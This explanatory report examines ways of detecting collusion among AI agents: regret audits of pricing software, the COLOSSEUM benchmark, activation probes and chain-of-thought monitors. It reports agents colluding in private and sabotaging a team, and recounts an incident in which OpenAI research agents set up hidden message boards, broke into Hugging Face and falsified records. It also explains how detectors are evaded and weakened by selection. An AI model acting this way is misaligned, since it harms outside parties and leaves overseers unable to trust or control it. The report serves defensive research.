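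Suppose a firm bids about $100 in each of 100 auctions, where the lowest bid wins, and it wins 20. The bidding records show that it would have won 30 if it had bid 2% less each time. If each contract costs the firm $c$, it earned 20 × (100 − $c$) and could have earned 30 × (98 − $c$), which is more if $c$ is below $94. An investigator who knows that such contracts cost around $80 has reason to suspect the firm of colluding. The test requires every bidder's bids, and a firm that merely misjudged its rivals could also fail it.

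Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if its prices come close to the best response to its market, including its rivals' current prices. They measure how far it falls short by its regret, the gap between the profit it made and the most it could have made by charging other prices. Calculating regret therefore requires an estimate of what the seller would have sold at those other prices. An auction's rules determine who would have won at a different price, but a shop has no such rules, so they use the random variation in prices that learning programs produce anyway.

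In the simulated market from the section on pricing agents, each seller earns $33.7 per round when both charge the collusive price of $1.93. Either could have earned $41.3 by cutting its own price to $1.66, so each has a regret of $7.6. At the competitive price of $1.47, regret is zero. An auditor could therefore detect the collusive price from one seller's data, without seeing any messages or the program.

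A seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation still fails this audit, because the audit compares its profit with what it would have earned by undercutting the price its rival actually charged. A seller that charges a high price only because it has never tried a lower one also fails. The audit is therefore stricter than American law, which allows sellers to keep prices high if they have no agreement to do so. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could require all pricing software to pass the audit.

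A seller that varies its price needs a more detailed check. Suppose two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, buyers value each product at random between 0 and 1, and the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. By my calculation, it earns 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would have earned it 0.177, so comparing it with single prices would not reveal a problem. But it would have earned 0.191 by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 and keeping the 0.30 price. The audit therefore uses *calibrated* regret, which measures how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one.

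Prices that move together do not count as evidence of collusion in this audit, because changes in demand can also move them together. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. An auditor would also need the sellers' sales data to judge the matching prices in Anthropic's market.

The audit needs a log of each price, the resulting sales, and the probabilities with which the program chose among its possible prices. The original version works only if every price has some chance of being chosen in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, since a shop may have good reasons never to charge certain prices, such as 3.00 when it could charge 2.99. Where the data don't show how much would have sold at a price, the refined audit assumes the highest regret that fits the data,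 so a seller has to supply enough information to clear itself. The audit needs a lot of data, so it suits busy online markets better than small shops.

Honest sellers with bad pricing software can fail the regret test. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to get. But a seller that charges too little by mistake also has high regret, even though its low prices don't harm customers.

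A bigger problem is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If an item cost $1.54 instead of $1, charging $1.93 would be the best response to a rival's price of $1.93, and regret would be zero. An auditor who assumed a cost of at most $1.10 would still find a regret of at least $5.2, but the collusive price would pass if the auditor allowed costs up to $1.54. Similarly, in Hartline and colleagues' simulations of Q-learning sellers, regret was high when the auditor knew the costs fairly precisely and low when the range of allowed costs extended far above the true ones. Regulators would have to investigate which costs are reasonable and could require vendors' software to log the costs that sellers enter.

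### Comparing actions with messages

Agents that schedule meetings or review code don't charge prices, but an auditor can still calculate regret if every possible combination of their choices has a known score. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use three tasks of this kind. Agents transfer patients and share resources between hospitals, assign software tickets, or schedule meetings. Each agent receives credit for part of the team's reward, and an agent's regret is

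$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's choice, $x_{-i}$ is the other agents' choices and $r_i$ is the agent's credited reward. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of agents outside a suspected alliance minus the average regret of agents inside it. If two allies could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently, while two other agents could have gained 4 and 2, the coalition advantage is 3 − 1 = 2. *Overall regret* is how far the whole team falls short of its best possible result.

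Nakamura and colleagues compared teams in which two agents had a private channel with teams that had no such channel. In one version, the pair had only the team's ordinary task. In the other, the prompt also told them to maximise their own combined reward. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows the results for 19 models.

| Effect of the private channel | Ordinary task only | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
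|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 models | 15 models |
| The judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 models | 15 models |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first column as evidence that many models collude without being told to, in ways the judge can't see. But one row counts any rise in advantage, while the other counts only a large rise in the rating. If the channel had no effect, advantage would still rise in about half of the models by chance, and the probability of it rising in 11 or more of the 19 would be about one in three. The results in the second column are much harder to explain by chance.

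The pair may also have gained an advantage through ordinary teamwork. In one message from the first version, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. Two agents with an extra way to talk can coordinate like this better than the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. They could do so by giving the same pair an extra channel that everyone can read.

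The judge's ratings may partly reflect how much an agent writes, because they rose more for wordy models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the terse Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another problem is that some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Such plans may fail because the agents coordinate badly or have no harmful options. An overseer should still want to know about them, since the same agents might succeed on another task.

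The hospital experiments show why an auditor needs more than one measure of actions as well. An alliance that included the agent controlling shared resources could usually gain an advantage while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, the same as with honest agents, so the team's total result would not have revealed the collusion. Alliances instructed to give up their own results to harm the hospitals raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3. Measuring only coalition advantage would miss this sabotage, because the saboteurs did badly too. This is a realistic concern because some of OpenAI's agents also gave up their own results to help the group.

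These audits require someone who can read every channel, knows which agents to suspect and can calculate the best result. OpenAI's agents created a channel that nobody had planned to read, on tasks whose best results nobody could calculate. Overall regret, like the team's score, also doesn't measure harm to people outside the team. Two pricing agents scored on their joint profit would have no overall regret at the collusive price, whatever their customers paid. Hartline's audit detects that price because it compares what each seller earned with what it could have earned by acting alone.

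### Probes on a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs of collusion that don't appear in its messages. As a language model reads and writes, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small program that classifies these numbers. Usually it multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a warning. Researchers set the weights using activations from agents they know to be colluding and agents they know to be honest. Such probes have already detected lying by single models.

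Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) applied probes to groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. The main part contains 50 committee discussions in 17 fields, which can supply training examples for the probes. The second tests whether the probes still work when agents collude on different tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews or slanting the news. In the third, agents playing blackjack count cards together and pass information through public signals with a hidden meaning.

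Some agents can collude even if most of the group is honest, and the monitor has no information about which ones to suspect. Eight agents can form 247 alliances of two or more. Rose and colleagues therefore tested several ways to combine the agents' scores, including looking for the most suspicious agent or subgroup, and found that none was best for every task and model.

The probes' results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On blackjack, a task the probes had not been trained on, the best method of combining scores reached between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts with some examples of collusion to guide it, caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups. The probes' results slightly overstate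 how well they would work in practice, because they are for whichever method turned out best, and a developer would have to choose one in advance.

A monitor that keeps checking a conversation also has more chances to raise a false alarm. With an independent 1% risk at each check, 100 checks would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Rose and colleagues describe a standard remedy. After each message, the monitor calculates how many times more likely the message's score would be under collusion than under honesty, and multiplies this ratio by those from earlier messages. If it raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it. This guarantee holds only if the monitor's assumptions about how honest agents score are correct.

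In NARCBench, the experimenters told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on collusion that arose without instruction. In one set of 229 such episodes, agents discussed their coordination openly in only two, so reading transcripts would have revealed little of the collusion. The probes transferred only partly to these cases.

### What the probes had learned to recognise

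*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) argues that high scores like these come largely from the way researchers test probes. In the main experiment, three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B form a committee, discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. Some members receive a secret instruction to steer the committee towards the option that the evidence doesn't support, and they can usually discuss this in private.

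Part of the problem is that a monitor that scores the conversation after the vote has access to the result. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the wrong option has an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations, but it detects nothing before the vote, when a warning would be useful. NARCBench also scores its committees after they vote.

In earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction. To check for this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The NARCBench probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly.

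A probe trained with refusers as examples of honest agents separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages and had the model reprocess the public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. With two other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The unfamiliar input may explain some of this drop. The probe also flagged 59% of committees whose instructed agents never acted on the instruction, compared with 90% of those whose agents did.

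The third problem is with the claim that probes beat monitors that read messages. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote, so a reader of the public discussion had almost no evidence of collusion to find. The table shows how many attempts each detector caught before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that reads the votes | 0% |
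| Best reader of members' public positions | 5% |
| Published probe method, retrained | 6% |
| Language models reading the discussion | 10–25% |
| Programs that classify text | 18–20% |
| Probe trained only on agents' own choices | 19% |
| The same probe with examples of honest agents added | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |

The probe trained only on agents' own choices used agents that all received the same prompt, which let them decide whether to collude, so it could not succeed by recognising the instruction. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone, so activations contain some information about an agent's decision. But the probe caught only 19% of attempts, or 45% when its training also included honest agents without any instruction to collude. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private, as good teammates often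 do.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high if collusion is rare. If 100 of 100,000 groups collude, the probe in the second-to-last row would flag 45 of them along with 999 honest groups, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. It could help investigators decide which transcripts to read, but a developer should not shut down a group based on an alarm alone.

These findings greatly weaken the claim that probes can detect when agents have decided to collude. They don't directly explain the blackjack result, which Mohsin and Rahman did not test. But NARCBench's card counters were also following instructions, so the same doubt applies to that result.

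A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the overseer can't see them. In July 2026, for instance, recruiters on the message board told other agents what to do. A similar probe might have flagged the agents that read those messages, though perhaps also the few that refused. Probes may also detect goals learned in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of collusion into some agents' weights and didn't mention it in any prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its usual threshold it flagged 21% of groups with honestly trained agents. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

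When agents developed collusion on their own and discussed it openly, the probe trained with refusers did no better than chance, while a program that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89. Probes therefore can't replace reading what the agents write. Probes also need access to every agent's activations, which companies don't have when they use a closed model through its developer's service.

### How OpenAI missed the July attack

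The chain of thought is often the most direct evidence of what an agent intends. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning do far better than those that see only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. It found most leading reasoning models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. One reason monitoring works is that models have difficulty controlling their reasoning (OpenAI, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*).

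According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents reasoned openly about cheating in July 2026 and the company recorded their reasoning, but it had mostly used its chain-of-thought monitors on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests like the one in which the attack began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about network scans leads staff to agents using a software store as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
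| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads staff to a serious break-in to the store. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach. |

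Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. That alert came from attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure that had played no part in the break-in. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach before OpenAI did, so developers should make it easy for outsiders to report suspicious activity to them.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were. But OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after it knew what had happened, and detecting a known incident is easier than detecting a new one. The claim also doesn't cover how many false alarms the monitor would raise in an ordinary week.

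An earlier page might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, staff received an alert, identified the message board and left the test running. Under the new rules, staff who receive a page are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. False alarms that staff can't quickly explain will therefore interrupt research.

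Communication between agents isn't by itself a warning sign, because OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. An operator can instead look for messages outside the channels it provided. This will still produce some false alarms, because agents in training often left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test whether the system worked, and only later did other agents find the notes and start to reply.

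Reading agents' reasoning can help when other records are unreliable. When agents falsified records of their actions, Wijk and colleagues could still tell from the agents' reasoning what they were doing. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These reports are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received.

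A monitor can't detect plans that an agent never writes down. It can also miss a plan that is spread across several agents, each with an innocent-looking part. Often only the developer has access to full chains of thought, so outside investigators need the developer's cooperation, as Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's.

### When the investigator runs on a suspect model

GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the transcripts for the investigators, had also powered some of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that they can't rule out that the model lied or deliberately misled them. They were particularly concerned that reading about agents that colluded might make it more likely to collude itself. They noticed no specific lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

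By the definitions used here, this overseer shared an origin with the agents it examined, so it could have belonged to their in-group. There is no evidence that it protected them. The errors that Wijk and colleagues noticed, such as adopting the viewpoint of the agent in a transcript, could have come from poor judgement alone. But either favouritism or poor judgement would make the agents look better than they were.

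Investigators could measure this risk by inserting transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and counting how many the model reports. They could also have a model from another developer read the same sample, although the experiments on group favouritism suggest that it might not be neutral either. If GPT-5.6 Sol missed more misconduct in transcripts from its own copies than in those from another model, that would be evidence of favouritism rather than general inaccuracy.

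### Selecting agents that pass the test

If a developer deletes the agents that a detector flags for collusion, or trains the behaviour out of them, the detector's output becomes part of the agents' score. Selection then favours agents that the detector doesn't flag, which include both honest agents and colluders it misses.

Suppose 20 of 100 teams collude, and a detector flags 80% of colluding teams and 1% of honest ones. The developer deletes the flagged teams, which leaves 4 colluding teams and about 79 honest ones, and replaces the deleted teams with copies of those that remain. The share of teams that collude falls from 20% to about 5%. If the detector missed the 4 colluding teams by chance, it will catch most of their copies in later rounds, and collusion will almost disappear.

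If the detector missed the remaining colluders because of some lasting feature of their behaviour, their copies will share it, and the detector will miss those too. If collusion also lets a team produce 20% more copies per round than an honest team, about 26% of teams will collude after ten more rounds, which is more than at the start. All the detector's alarms during those rounds will be false, so a developer who relied on it would believe the problem was solved.

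Training can weaken a detector further, because it can produce behaviour that no earlier agent showed. If a reward penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, an agent can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The reward alone doesn't determine which it will learn. Many researchers therefore advise against grading the chain of thought during training. OpenAI plans to use models to discourage misbehaviour in more of its reinforcement learning. If those models grade the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, the monitors may become less reliable.

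There is little direct evidence on how quickly this would happen to collusion probes. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitoring, one of their probe-based monitors caught 71% of attempts instead of 87%. Most of the loss came from a general shift in scores, and adjusting the threshold recovered much of it. They did not train any agents against a probe, which would be a harder test.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one detector out of training and out of decisions about which agents to copy, and using it to check whether the other detectors still work. When it raises an alarm, they can look for the cause, such as impossible tasks or a shared store that agents can write to, and fix it. Discarding a model after an alarm is also selection, but choosing among a few models applies much less selection pressure than millions of training steps.

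The danger is smaller when a detector measures the harm itself instead of something that usually accompanies it. If firms kept only pricing programs that pass Hartline's audit, they would be selecting for low regret. Hartline and colleagues point out that sellers can't all have vanishing calibrated regret while their prices stay above the competitive level. Selection on this audit should therefore lower prices, as long as every seller has to pass it and the auditor has a good estimate of their costs.
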